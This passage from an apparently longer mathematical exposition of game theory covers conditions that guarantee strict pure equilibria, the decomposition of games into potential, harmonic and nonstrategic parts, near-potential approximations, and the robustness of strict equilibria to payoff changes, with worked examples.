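A game can have a strict equilibrium without having a potential of any kind. One example is the version of matching pennies in the previous section with the extra strategy Out, which hurts both players if only one of them chooses it. We can add such a strategy to any finite game with two or more players, and the enlarged game has a strict equilibrium even if the original had none. So if a property carries over to every smaller game formed by deleting strategies, it can't be necessary for a strict equilibrium. Having a potential is such a property, because a potential for the whole game is also one for each smaller game.

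Several other conditions guarantee a pure equilibrium, and some of them also rule out ties there.

### Removing dominated strategies

A strategy strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff against every combination of the other players' strategies. Deleting dominated strategies can make further strategies dominated, so one repeats this until no dominated strategies remain. If a single profile remains, the game is dominance solvable, and in a finite game that profile is a strict equilibrium.

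This holds because the strategies in s₋ᵢ are never deleted, and no strategy of player i does better against them than a best reply. So no step can delete a best reply to s₋ᵢ. Since sᵢ is player i's only surviving strategy, it is the unique best reply. The same argument works when the dominating strategy is mixed.

*A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) adds that s is then the game's only equilibrium, pure or mixed, and that the order of deletion doesn't matter. *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (Crescenzi, 2025) shows that the order can matter in infinite games.

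One of Apt's examples is Hotelling's location game. Two vendors each choose one of 11 points on a line. Each point has one customer, who goes to the nearer vendor, and the vendors split any customer who is equally far from both. Point 2 strictly dominates point 1, and point 10 strictly dominates point 11. Once the end points are removed, 3 dominates 2 and 9 dominates 10. After five rounds only the middle point remains. Each vendor gets 5.5 customers there and would get 5 by moving one point away, so the margin is 0.5.

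This game has no potential, not even a generalized ordinal one, because the vendors can return to their starting points through moves that each gain the mover 3 customers. If vendor 1 starts at point 3 and vendor 2 at point 2, vendor 2 can jump to 10, vendor 1 can jump to 9, vendor 2 can return to 2, and vendor 1 can return to 3.

Some strategies are strictly dominated only by a mixture of others. In a guessing game with three or more players, each picks a whole number from 1 to 100, and those closest to two thirds of the average split a prize of 1. A mixture that usually picks 99 and gives every lower number a small probability strictly dominates 100. Choosing 99 alone doesn't, because both 99 and 100 earn nothing if everyone else picks 1. Eliminating the highest remaining number this way for 99 rounds leaves only the profile in which everyone picks 1. With n players, this profile's margin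 is 1/n, since a deviator loses their whole share of the prize.

A more inclusive procedure deletes every strategy that is not a best reply to any combination of the others' pure strategies. The argument above still applies, so a single surviving profile is again strict. In this game of Apt's, no strategy dominates another:

| | Y | X |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | **2**, **1** |
| **B** | **2**, 0 | 0, **1** |
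| **C** | 1, **2** | 1, 1 |

C is never a best reply. Once C is removed, the column player always prefers X, and the row player then prefers A, so (A, X) is the only pure equilibrium and it is strict. The game also has mixed equilibria. In one of them, the row player plays A, B and C with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the column player plays X and Y with probability 1/2 each.

Weak dominance, where one strategy never does worse than another and sometimes does better, guarantees less. If removing weakly dominated strategies leaves a single profile, that profile is a pure equilibrium, but it may not be strict. The removal can also delete equilibria. Apt adds a strategy called Edge to matching pennies, with a payoff of −1 for both players whenever either chooses it. (Edge, Edge) is the only pure equilibrium, and the removal deletes it because Heads and Tails each weakly dominate Edge.

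Deleting weakly dominated strategies never removes a strict equilibrium, since each of its strategies is the unique best reply to the others. Anyone looking only for strict equilibria can therefore shrink the table by deleting these strategies, then check any remaining equilibrium against the original payoffs.

### Supermodular games

In a supermodular game, each player's strategies have an order from low to high, and raising one's strategy pays at least as much when the others' strategies are higher. In symbols, if x′ is higher than x and no strategy in s′₋ᵢ is lower than in s₋ᵢ, then

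uᵢ(x′, s′₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x, s′₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(x′, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x, s₋ᵢ).

In *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) list price competition, bank runs and the adoption of new technology among the applications. If a strategy has several components, they also require that raising one makes raising the others more worthwhile.

The existence proof usually relies on Tarski's theorem, which says that an increasing function from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point. (A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.) If each player's strategies form a finite ranked list, there is a direct proof:

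1. Let b be player i's smallest best reply to s₋ᵢ. Every strategy below b does strictly worse than b against s₋ᵢ. By the inequality above, it also does worse than b when the others' strategies are higher. So i's smallest best reply never falls when the others move up.
2. Start with everyone at their lowest strategy, and move all players at once to their smallest best replies. Nobody can move down on this first step, and by step 1 nobody moves down later.
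3. The strategies are finite in number, so the climb stops. It stops at a pure equilibrium, the smallest one. A descent from the top, using the largest best replies, stops at the largest.

Here is a supermodular game in which each player chooses 0, 1 or 2:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0, **0** | 0, −1 | 0, −2 |
| **1** | **1**, 0 | **1**, **2** | 1, 1 |
| **2** | −1, 0 | −1, **2** | **2**, 1 |

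The climb goes from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the descent goes from (2, 2) through (2, 1) to (1, 1). The profile (1, 1) is the only pure equilibrium, and it is strict with margin 1. But the players can cycle through (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), and the player who moves gains 1 at every step. So the game has no generalized ordinal potential.

The only equilibrium here had to be strict. By step 1, any strategy the climb leaves behind is strictly dominated. Milgrom and Roberts prove in general that every strategy that survives the removal of strictly dominated strategies lies between the smallest and largest equilibria. If a supermodular game has just one pure equilibrium, the smallest and largest equilibria are the same, so the game is dominance solvable. If the game is also finite, that equilibrium is strict.

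With several equilibria, ties can remain at all of them:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **High** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

None of the three pure equilibria is strict, because the row player is indifferent at (Low, Low), the column player at (High, High), and both at (High, Low). Supermodularity is defined by inequalities, so when strategies form ranked lists, supermodular games fill a region of positive measure in the space of all games. Almost all games in that region, however, have no ties, so a generic supermodular game has a strict equilibrium.

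Some games become supermodular when described differently. The conclusions depend only on how payoffs compare, so it is enough for the logarithms of the payoffs to satisfy the inequality. Milgrom and Roberts use this for price competition. In a two-player game where each player gains less from raising their strategy when the other's is higher, as with quantities in many two-firm markets, reversing the order of one player's strategies makes the game supermodular. This doesn't extend to three such players, because at least two of them would have their strategies ordered in the same direction, and the inequality would fail between them.

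The freedom to choose an order also makes the condition less informative. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) note in *Strategic complementarity in games* that most games would satisfy it if one could choose the order after finding the equilibria.

### Games in which players move in turn

In a finite game tree where players observe all earlier moves, backward induction finds a pure equilibrium. One picks a best action at each final decision, replaces that decision with the resulting payoffs, and works back to the start. But, as in the earlier game trees, a player who changes only their choices at unreached decisions gets the same payoff.

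Moving in turn can therefore remove a strict equilibrium. Apt and Simon, in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, let the row player in a Prisoner's Dilemma move first. The column player's plan CD means cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection:

| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | **2**, 2 | 0, 3 (=) | 0, 3 (=) |
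| **Defect** | **3**, 0 | 1, 1 (=) | **3**, 0 | **1**, 1 (=) |

When the players move simultaneously, mutual defection is a strict equilibrium with margin 1. When they move in turn, the only pure equilibrium is (Defect, DD), and the column player could switch to CD without losing anything. In matching pennies, moving in turn creates two pure equilibria where there were none, but both have ties.

The number of tied plans can be very large. In Apt and Simon's version of the ultimatum game, player 1 proposes one of 101 ways to divide a good and player 2 accepts or rejects. Play reaches only one of player 2's 101 decisions, so 2¹⁰⁰ plans lead to the same result as the equilibrium plan.

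In a strict equilibrium of such a game, the path of play must pass through every decision point that offers a choice, and each player must lose by leaving that path. Few trees allow this. However, if no player is indifferent between any two ends of the tree, every deviation from a pure equilibrium either leaves the path of play unchanged or makes the deviating player worse off. That is as good as strictness for many purposes, but a theorem that assumes a strict equilibrium of the payoff table still doesn't apply.

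### Aggregative games

In an aggregative game, a player's payoff depends on their own strategy and on a summary of everyone's strategies, such as total output. This structure alone does not guarantee a pure Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies has none, but it is aggregative because, if we number the two sides of the coin 0 and 1, its payoffs depend only on each player's own choice and whether the sum is even.

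Kukushkin (2005), in *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, gives conditions that do guarantee a pure equilibrium. In the simplest case, strategies are numbers and player i responds to the weighted sum

σᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ, taken over the other players j.

The weights must be reciprocal (aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ), and each player's best replies must not fall as σᵢ rises. Weights may be negative, so the condition covers players who lower their strategies when others raise theirs. Under these conditions, every path of improving best replies in a finite game ends at a pure equilibrium.

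The proof in effect replaces player i's payoff with xᵢσᵢ − cᵢ(xᵢ), choosing the cost function cᵢ to reproduce i's best replies. Because the weights are reciprocal, the new payoffs have the exact potential

Σᵢ<ⱼ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ).

An improving best reply in the original game raises this function, apart from an adjustment for strategies that are never best replies. Other improving moves may lower it, so it isn't a potential for the original game in the stronger senses.

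In Kukushkin's example, the owners of neighbouring car parks choose how much lighting to install. The amount of light that spills from one car park to another depends on the distance between them, so it is the same in both directions. Suppose there are three owners, one lamp lights all three car parks, a lamp costs c, and each owner loses 1 if everything is dark. If c is between 0 and 1, the equilibria with exactly one lamp are strict, and their margin is the smaller of c and 1 − c. If c is exactly 1, pure equilibria still exist but none is strict.

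The guarantee fails without reciprocity. Suppose three car parks form a ring and each gets light only from the next one. An owner with c between 0 and 1 then wants a lamp only if the next owner has none. The three owners can't all do the opposite of the next owner, so there is no pure equilibrium.

### Unilaterally competitive games

Kats and Thisse (1992) introduced unilaterally competitive games, in which a deviation raises the deviator's payoff exactly when it lowers everyone else's. Iimura (2017) proves in *Unilaterally competitive games with more than two players* that these games always have a pure equilibrium when there are three or more players. Two-player games in this class, such as matching pennies, may have none.

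Iimura illustrates the result with a game of De Wolf's, in which player 1 chooses u or d, player 2 chooses l or r, and player 3 chooses A or B:

| | l, A | r, A | l, B | r, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | **2**, **2**, **2** | **7**, 1, 3 | 3, **7**, 1 | **6**, 0, **4** |
| **d** | 1, 3, **7** | 0, **4**, **6** | **4**, **6**, 0 | 5, 5, 5 |

The profile (u, l, A) is a strict equilibrium with margin 1. Six of the other profiles form an improvement cycle with gains alternating between 1 and 7, so this game has no potential either.

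The proof fixes one player's strategy, say player 3's. Whenever another player gains, player 3 loses, so −u₃ is an ordinal potential for the game between the other two, and that game has a pure equilibrium. The equilibrium is (u, l) when player 3 plays A, which gives player 3 a payoff of 2, and (d, l) when player 3 plays B, which gives 0. Player 3 chooses A for the higher payoff, and (u, l, A) is an equilibrium of the whole game.

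The last step, showing that player 3 can't gain by deviating, requires a third player. Two players can't cycle through four strategy profiles by improving in turn, as they do in matching pennies, because each improvement would lower the third player's payoff, which must return to its starting value when the cycle ends.

Iimura also proves that if a player is indifferent between the equilibrium and a deviation, the deviation leads to another equilibrium. A unique pure equilibrium is therefore strict. Kats and Thisse showed that if there are several equilibria, any combination of their strategies is also an equilibrium with the same payoffs. At each equilibrium, some player can then switch strategies without changing their payoff, so none of the equilibria is strict. So with three or more players, a unilaterally competitive game has a strict equilibrium exactly when it has only one pure equilibrium.

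### Testing a proposed condition

Luckraz surveys these classes and proposes more general conditions that would cover several of them at once, but some of the theorems are false as stated. Matching pennies is a quick test of such conditions. It has no pure equilibrium, so no condition it satisfies can guarantee one.

- One proposed condition uses several functions on profiles, and every profitable deviation must raise some weighted sum of them. The weights may change from one deviation to the next. The players' own payoff functions satisfy this in every game, including matching pennies. The proof adds up the weights of all deviations, but a deviation that raises its own weighted sum may lower the others.
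- Another theorem says that unilaterally competitive games have no improvement cycles. Matching pennies is a counterexample with two players, and De Wolf's game is one with three.
- A test for exact potentials in aggregative games leaves out the effect of a player's own move on the aggregate. For matching pennies it reduces to 0 = 0, although the game has no potential.
- A further condition requires that the players' total payoff differ at every profile, and that all profitable best replies from any one profile change the total in the same direction. At each profile of matching pennies only one player can gain, so the direction is never in conflict. We can make the totals differ by adding to each player's payoff a small amount that depends only on the other player's choice, which leaves every gain unchanged.

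Luckraz states that any finite game has a nearby game with the same best replies and a different total payoff at every profile. The proof changes payoffs one profile at a time, which can break ties and so remove some best replies. With two or more players, the same small additions repair the proof. They change each player's payoff by an amount that depends only on the others' strategies, so they preserve every tie and every margin.

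The paper also presents a supermodular game as having no ordinal potential. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and player 1 receives x₁(x₂ + 2x₃), with the other players' payoffs following the same pattern in cyclic order. The proof compares the sizes of gains, which rules out only an exact potential. The game does have an ordinal potential, equal to 0 if at most one player chooses 1, 1 if two do, and 2 if all three do. Everyone choosing 1 is a strict equilibrium with margin 3, while everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium with ties.

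### Conditions for strictness in finite games

| Condition | What it guarantees | What strictness also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Removing strictly dominated strategies leaves one profile | A unique equilibrium, which is strict | Nothing |
| Removing strategies that are never best replies leaves one profile | A unique pure equilibrium, which is strict | Nothing |
| Removing weakly dominated strategies leaves one profile | A pure equilibrium | No ties at that profile in the original table |
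| Supermodular game | A smallest and a largest pure equilibrium | Only one pure equilibrium, or no ties at one of them |
| Players move in turn and observe all earlier moves | A pure equilibrium | A path through every decision point that each player loses by leaving |
| Aggregative game with reciprocal weights and best replies that don't fall as the weighted sum rises | A pure equilibrium at the end of every path of improving best replies | No ties at the equilibrium |
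| Unilaterally competitive game with three or more players | A pure equilibrium, with the same payoffs at all of them | Only one pure equilibrium |

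## Separating the potential part of a game from the cyclic part

If a game has no exact potential, a function on profiles may still match part of each deviator's gain. Candogan and colleagues show how to write any finite game as the sum of three games: a potential part, a harmonic part whose incentives only run in cycles, and a nonstrategic part that affects payoffs but not incentives. This game from Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, serves as an example:

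| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | **8**, 2 | 8, **8** |
| **B** | 2, 2 | **12**, **10** |

The profile (B, B) is a strict equilibrium with margin 4. Along the cycle (A, A) → (A, B) → (B, B) → (B, A) → (A, A), the player who switches at each step gains 6, 4, −8 and 6, respectively. These gains sum to 8, not 0, so the game has no exact potential.

### The three parts

The nonstrategic part gives each player their average payoff over their own strategies, with the others' strategies fixed. For example, if the column player chooses A, the row player gets 8 or 2, so the row player's nonstrategic payoff is 5 whichever strategy they choose. Subtracting this part doesn't change what any player gains by switching strategies. It produces a normalised game, in which each player's payoffs sum to zero over their own strategies when the others' strategies are fixed.

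The other two parts divide the gains between them. The potential part contributes the change in some function φ on profiles. The harmonic part contributes the rest, and its gains sum to zero over all deviations from any one profile. A game is harmonic if its own gains have this property:

Σᵢ Σₜᵢ [uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] = 0 at every profile s.

In the example, the harmonic part has a gain of 2 on every edge in the direction of the cycle. At each profile, one player gains 2 by moving forward and the other loses 2 by moving back. Subtracting 2 from each original gain leaves 4, 2, −10 and 4, which sum to zero. Setting φ = 0 at (A, A) then gives 4 at (A, B), 6 at (B, B) and −4 at (B, A). The payoffs split as follows:

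| Profile | Original game | Nonstrategic | Potential | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 8, 2 | 5, 5 | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |
| (A, B) | 8, 8 | 10, 5 | −1, 2 | −1, 1 |
| (B, A) | 2, 2 | 5, 6 | −2, −5 | −1, 1 |
| (B, B) | 12, 10 | 10, 6 | 1, 5 | 1, −1 |

The harmonic part is matching pennies, with A as heads and B as tails.

Candogan and colleagues derive the split from the Helmholtz decomposition, a theorem about flows on graphs. In general, the theorem also produces a component for cycles around triangles. Games don't have this component because every triangle in a game's graph consists of one player switching among three strategies, and that player's gains around the triangle sum to zero.

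### Finding the potential part

The potential part is a least-squares fit. We choose φ to minimise the sum, over all edges, of the squared difference between the deviator's gain and the change in φ. Setting the derivative with respect to each φ(s) to zero gives one equation per profile:

the sum of φ(s) − φ(t) over all neighbours t of s = the sum of the deviators' losses over all deviations from s.

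In the example, the losses add up to 0 at (A, A), 2 at (A, B), 12 at (B, B) and −14 at (B, A). If φ(A, A) = 0, the equation at (A, A) gives φ(B, A) = −φ(A, B). The equation at (B, B) then becomes 2φ(B, B) = 12, so φ(B, B) = 6, and the equation at (A, B) gives φ(A, B) = 4.

The solution is unique up to an additive constant. At every profile, the difference between two solutions equals the average of that difference over the neighbouring profiles. Where the difference is largest, it must therefore have the same value at all neighbouring profiles. The same argument applies to their neighbours, and so on through the whole graph, so the difference is constant.

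Sandholm's components, described earlier, give a formula for φ that avoids solving these equations. In each component, we average the active players' payoffs, weighting each player i by kᵢ, the number of i's strategies. The sum of these averages over all components is φ. This works because, within a component, adding up player i's losses over all of i's deviations gives kᵢ times i's payoff if i is active and zero otherwise.

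In the example, the row player's centred matrix has 2.5 on the diagonal and −2.5 elsewhere, and the column player's has 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. Their average has 1.5 on the diagonal and −1.5 elsewhere. The row player's choice adds 0.5 for A or −0.5 for B, and the column player's choice adds −3.5 for A or 3.5 for B. The totals are −1.5 at (A, A), 2.5 at (A, B), −5.5 at (B, A) and 4.5 at (B, B). These are the earlier values of φ minus 1.5.

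The potential and harmonic gains are orthogonal, so their products sum to zero over all edges. The sums of their squares therefore add up to the sum for the original gains, here 136 + 16 = 152. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) defines the potential share as the potential part's fraction of this total, which is 136/152, or about 89%, in this game. Potentialness, which a later section applies to random and economic games, also measures the relative size of the potential part.

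### Formulas for two players

Candogan and colleagues give explicit formulas for two players with k strategies each. Let R and C be the row and column players' normalised payoff matrices, and define

- S = (R + C)/2
- D = (R − C)/2
- Γ(x, y) = half the difference between the average of R in row x and the average of C in column y.

In the potential part, the row player's payoff is S + Γ and the column player's is S − Γ. In the harmonic part, their payoffs are D − Γ and Γ − D. At (B, B) in the example, R = 2 and C = 4, so S = 3 and D = −1. The row average is −0.5 and the column average is 3.5, so Γ = −2. The potential payoffs are therefore 1 and 5, and the harmonic payoffs are 1 and −1, as in the table.

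The harmonic part can also be computed from the two centred matrices without normalising first. Suppose the row player has k₁ strategies, the column player has k₂, and D is the row player's centred matrix minus the column player's. The harmonic payoffs are then k₂/(k₁ + k₂) × D for the row player and −k₁/(k₁ + k₂) × D for the column player. In the example, the row player's harmonic payoff at (A, A) is (2.5 − 0.5)/2 = 1.

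### The size of each part

For a game with n players and M profiles, where player i has kᵢ strategies, the potential part has M − 1 dimensions because φ has one value per profile and adding a constant to φ has no effect. The nonstrategic part has M/kᵢ dimensions for each player i, one for each combination of the other players' strategies. The harmonic part has the remaining (n − 1)M − Σᵢ M/kᵢ + 1 dimensions.

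| Players | Strategies each | All payoffs | Potential | Harmonic | Nonstrategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 99 | 81 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 | 10,240 | 1,023 | 4,097 | 5,120 |

The harmonic part has as many dimensions as Sen's test for an exact potential has equations, because a game has an exact potential if and only if its harmonic part is zero. In a game with ten players and two strategies each, the harmonic part has about four times as many dimensions as the potential part.

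The nonstrategic part affects only how good the equilibria are for the players. A profile is Pareto optimal if no other profile is better for some player and at least as good for everyone else. Candogan and colleagues prove that one can make the Pareto optimal profiles of any game exactly its pure equilibria by changing only the nonstrategic part.

### Harmonic games have no strict equilibrium

A harmonic game has no strict equilibrium. At a strict equilibrium every deviation has a negative gain, so the gains from all deviations add up to a negative number, but in a harmonic game they add up to zero at every profile.

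At a non-strict pure equilibrium, no gain is positive, so the same sum can be zero only if every gain is zero. Every player must then be indifferent among all of their strategies. For example, matching pennies remains harmonic if we add a third strategy, Pass, that gives both players 0 whenever either of them chooses it. (Pass, Pass) is then a pure equilibrium, but neither player would lose anything by switching to heads or tails. Since such an equilibrium requires ties, Candogan and colleagues conclude that almost all harmonic games have no pure equilibrium.

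Every harmonic game has an equilibrium in which all players choose uniformly at random. When only one player is active in one of Sandholm's components, the average in the formula for φ is that player's payoff, so the potential part contains the whole component. Harmonic games therefore have no such components, so a player whose opponents all mix uniformly gets the same expected payoff from every strategy.

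If all players have the same number of strategies, the payoffs in a normalised harmonic game sum to zero at every profile. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) describes these games as the normalised zero-sum games. Normalisation is necessary because a zero-sum game can also have an exact potential. In an example from Candogan and colleagues, each player can either do nothing or take 1 from the other. Taking always raises a player's payoff by 1, so the profile in which both take is a strict equilibrium with margin 1. The players' interests are directly opposed, but the game's harmonic part is zero.

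### Where strict equilibria can occur

In a general game, the harmonic gains still cancel when we add up all deviations from one profile. The equation used to find φ is therefore an identity that holds at every profile s:

Σᵢ Σₜᵢ [uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] = Σₜ [φ(s) − φ(t)],

where the sum on the right runs over all neighbours t of s. At (B, B), the row player would lose 4 by deviating and the column player would lose 8. The potential part drops by 2 and 10 on the same moves, so both sides equal 12.

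Dividing by the number of neighbours shows that the average loss from deviating equals φ(s) minus the average of φ over the neighbours. At a strict equilibrium, every loss is at least the margin, so φ(s) exceeds the average of φ over the neighbours by at least the margin. At (B, B), φ is 6 and the neighbours average 0, so the difference is 6, which is more than the margin of 4.

A profile therefore can't be a strict equilibrium if φ there is no higher than its average over the neighbours, whatever harmonic part we add. The identity doesn't speed up a search of a payoff table, because checking the losses directly is just as easy.

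The potential part can be lower at a strict equilibrium than at a neighbouring profile. Suppose we lower the row player's payoff at (B, B) from 12 to 9. The profile is still a strict equilibrium, because the row player would lose 1 by deviating and the column player would lose 8. The gains around the cycle now sum to 5, so the harmonic part is 1.25 on each edge, and φ is 4.5 at (B, B) and 4.75 at (A, B). The row player gains 1 by moving from (A, B) to (B, B), although φ falls by 0.25.

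Conversely, a strict maximum of φ need not be an equilibrium. In the road-sharing game from the first section, φ is 1 when driver s is alone on a road, −1 when all three drivers share one, and 0 otherwise. If s is alone, every deviation lowers φ, by 2 for s and by 1 for each of the others. The drivers' actual losses from deviating are 4 for s, −1 for d₁ and 1 for d₂. The drops in φ and the actual losses both sum to 4, but d₁ gains by deviating, so the profile isn't an equilibrium.

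### The maximum pairwise difference

Least squares measures the total error of an approximation, but a player deciding whether to deviate cares about the gain from one particular move. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo therefore use the maximum pairwise difference, the largest amount by which the gain from any one unilateral deviation differs between two games:

d(G, Ĝ) = the maximum, over all s, i and tᵢ, of |[uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] − [ûᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − ûᵢ(s)]|.

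The games must have the same players and strategies, and û stands for the payoffs in Ĝ. The distance is zero if the games differ only in their nonstrategic parts. If no payoff differs by more than ε between the games, the distance is at most 2ε.

To find the nearest exact potential game, we choose φ to minimise the largest error on any edge:

minimise over φ: the maximum, over all neighbours s and t, of |uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s) − φ(t) + φ(s)|,

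where i is the player who moves between s and t. This is a convex program, because the maximum of absolute values of linear functions is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Near-Potential Games*, point out that one can rewrite it as a linear program and solve it in time polynomial in the number of profiles. To do so, we minimise a number d subject to the condition that every error lies between −d and d. With ten players and two strategies each, the program has 1,025 variables and 10,240 inequalities.

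For a game with two players and two strategies each, the distance to the nearest potential game is |c|/4, where c is the sum of the gains around the cycle. In any potential game this sum is zero, so the errors on the four edges must sum to c, and at least one of them must be |c|/4 or more in size. Subtracting c/4 from every gain makes the gains sum to zero, which gives a potential game with an error of exactly |c|/4 on each edge.

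In the example, c = 8 and the distance is 2. One nearest potential game is the sum of the potential and nonstrategic parts:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | **7**, 3 | 9, **7** |
| **B** | 3, 1 | **11**, **11** |

Every payoff differs from the original by 1 and every gain by 2.

For larger games, the same argument shows that if the gains along a closed path of L deviations sum to c, the distance is at least |c|/L. The largest of these bounds, d, is the exact distance. If we subtract d from the gain of every deviation, in both directions, no closed path has a positive total. Let φ(s) be the largest total along any path from a fixed reference profile to s. Each deviation then raises φ by at least its gain minus d. Applying this to the reverse deviation shows that φ rises by at most the gain plus d, so no error exceeds d.

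Checking squares is enough to tell whether the distance is zero, but measuring a nonzero distance can require longer cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, no square has an average gain above 1.5 per move. In one six-move cycle, however, the players take turns switching from losing to winning, and each switch gains 2, so the distance is 2.

The bound can also show that a proposed approximation is the best possible. The published version of *Dynamics in near-potential games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2013) includes a game in which two colleagues can each work, shirk at the office or shirk at home. If they shirk in the same place, one gets 1 and the other −1. Replacing these payoffs with 0 gives an exact potential game and changes no gain by more than 1. Around the square formed by the four outcomes in which both shirk, the gains are 25, −23, 25 and −23. They sum to 4, so by the bound, every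 exact potential game differs from the original by at least 1 in some gain.

### Comparison with least squares

In a game with two players and two strategies each, both methods spread the error evenly and find the same potential part. They can disagree in larger games. Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposition of games*, give the row player in matching pennies a second copy of tails. The column player now gains by choosing heads in two rows and by choosing tails in only one, so the least-squares potential is higher when the column player chooses heads:

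| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| **Tails** | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Tails (copy)** | 0.2 | −0.2 |

At (Heads, Heads), the column player gains 2 by switching to Tails, but φ falls by 1.2, an error of 3.2. A constant φ has no error above 2, although its squared errors sum to 28 instead of 25.6. The copy creates a potential part where there was none, but it doesn't change the maximum pairwise distance, because moves between the two copies have zero gain and so can't raise the average gain around a cycle.

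The maximum pairwise difference also gives a simple bound on approximate equilibria. At a pure equilibrium of the nearest potential game, no deviation has a positive gain in that game, so no deviation at that equilibrium gains more than d in the original game. In the example, the bound is 2. Candogan and colleagues' bound for least squares is the maximum over players of 2α/√kᵢ, where α² is the sum of the squared payoff differences, with player i's differences weighted by kᵢ. Here α = 4, so the bound is about 5.7. Least squares has the advantage of an explicit formula.

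### Weighted and ordinal potentials

Both measures depend on the units of each player's payoffs. Abdou and colleagues double the row player's payoffs in matching pennies, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged. The gains around the cycle become 4, 2, 4 and 2, so the harmonic part is 3 on each edge and the potential part is no longer zero.

The opposite can also happen, as the main example shows. If we multiply the column player's payoffs by 5, the gains around the cycle become 30, 4, −40 and 6, which sum to zero. The original game therefore has a weighted potential, and its harmonic part comes only from the units in which the payoffs are measured.

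Abdou and colleagues generalise the decomposition by attaching positive weights to each player's own strategies and to the combinations of the others' strategies. Adjusting these weights keeps the decomposition consistent when a strategy is duplicated or payoffs are rescaled. The generalised harmonic games have no strict equilibrium either, because every deviation from one would have a negative gain, and the positively weighted sum of those gains couldn't be zero, as the definition of a harmonic game requires.

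For fixed player weights, the weighted potential games form a linear subspace, and Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2010), in *A projection framework for near-potential games*, give an explicit formula for the nearest one. If the weights can vary, the set is no longer convex. The 2013 article on near-potential games proves this with two games, whose payoffs appear here beside their average:

| Profile | First game | Second game | Average |
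|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0, 0 | 4, 2 | 2, 1 |
| (A, B) | 0, 4 | 6, 0 | 3, 2 |
| (B, A) | 2, 0 | 0, 8 | 1, 4 |
| (B, B) | 8, 6 | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |

Both games have a weighted potential and a strict equilibrium, at (B, B) in the first and (A, A) in the second. In their average, the players can cycle through all four profiles, with the player who moves gaining 1 at every step, so the average game has neither an ordinal potential nor a pure equilibrium. The sets of weighted and ordinal potential games are therefore both nonconvex, and a search for the nearest such game can get stuck at a local minimum.

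Two papers offer ways around this for weighted potentials. *Weighted and Near Weighted Potential Games with Application to Game Theoretic Control* (Cheng and Ji, 2021) gives an algorithm that tests for a weighted potential without knowing the weights, and uses it to find the closest weighted potential game. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo's 2011 paper instead multiplies each player's payoffs by a weight of at least 1 and looks for the exact potential game nearest to the rescaled game. Choosing the weights and the potential together is still a convex program, and the lower limit of 1 rules out the trivial solution of all-zero weights. But the program minimizes distance in the rescaled units, so its solution generally isn't the weighted potential game nearest to the original.

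A nearest weighted or ordinal potential game may not exist. The two-firm game from the section on weaker potentials has no weighted potential, because firm 2's output doesn't affect firm 1's gain from selling a second unit. If that gain rose by any positive amount, however small, when firm 2 sold three units, the game would have a weighted potential. Monderer and Shapley's game with a tie has no ordinal potential, but it would have one if the column player preferred R to L at T by any positive amount. In both cases, games with the required potential exist arbitrarily close to the original game, so none of them is the nearest.

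## Whether a strict equilibrium survives a change in payoffs

A strict equilibrium survives small changes in payoffs because any player who deviates from it alone gets a strictly lower payoff. The smallest such loss, called the margin, determines how large a change the equilibrium is certain to survive.

### The margin test

Suppose s is a strict equilibrium with margin m in one game, and the maximum pairwise difference between this game and another is d. A player who deviates from s loses at least m in the first game. The gain from any deviation differs by at most d between the two games, so the player loses at least m − d in the second. If d is less than m, then s is also a strict equilibrium of the second game, with margin at least m − d. If d equals m, s is still a pure equilibrium, but a player may be indifferent between staying and deviating.

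Often we know only how much each payoff can change. If no payoff changes by more than e, the maximum pairwise difference is at most 2e, so the equilibrium remains strict if its margin m is greater than 2e. For example, rounding payoffs to the nearest 0.01 changes each by at most 0.005. An equilibrium with a margin of 0.03 in the rounded table is therefore also strict in the unrounded game, with a margin of at least 0.02.

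*Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2020) proves that m/2 is the exact limit for changes of this kind. The deviation that loses m becomes profitable if the deviator's payoff at s falls by slightly more than m/2 and the payoff after the deviation rises by the same amount. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the second section, mutual defection has m = 1, so it survives if every payoff moves by less than 0.5, but changing two payoffs by 0.6 each can break it. The paper calls m/2 the "margin of robustness", but its own Prisoner's Dilemma example leaves out the division by 2.

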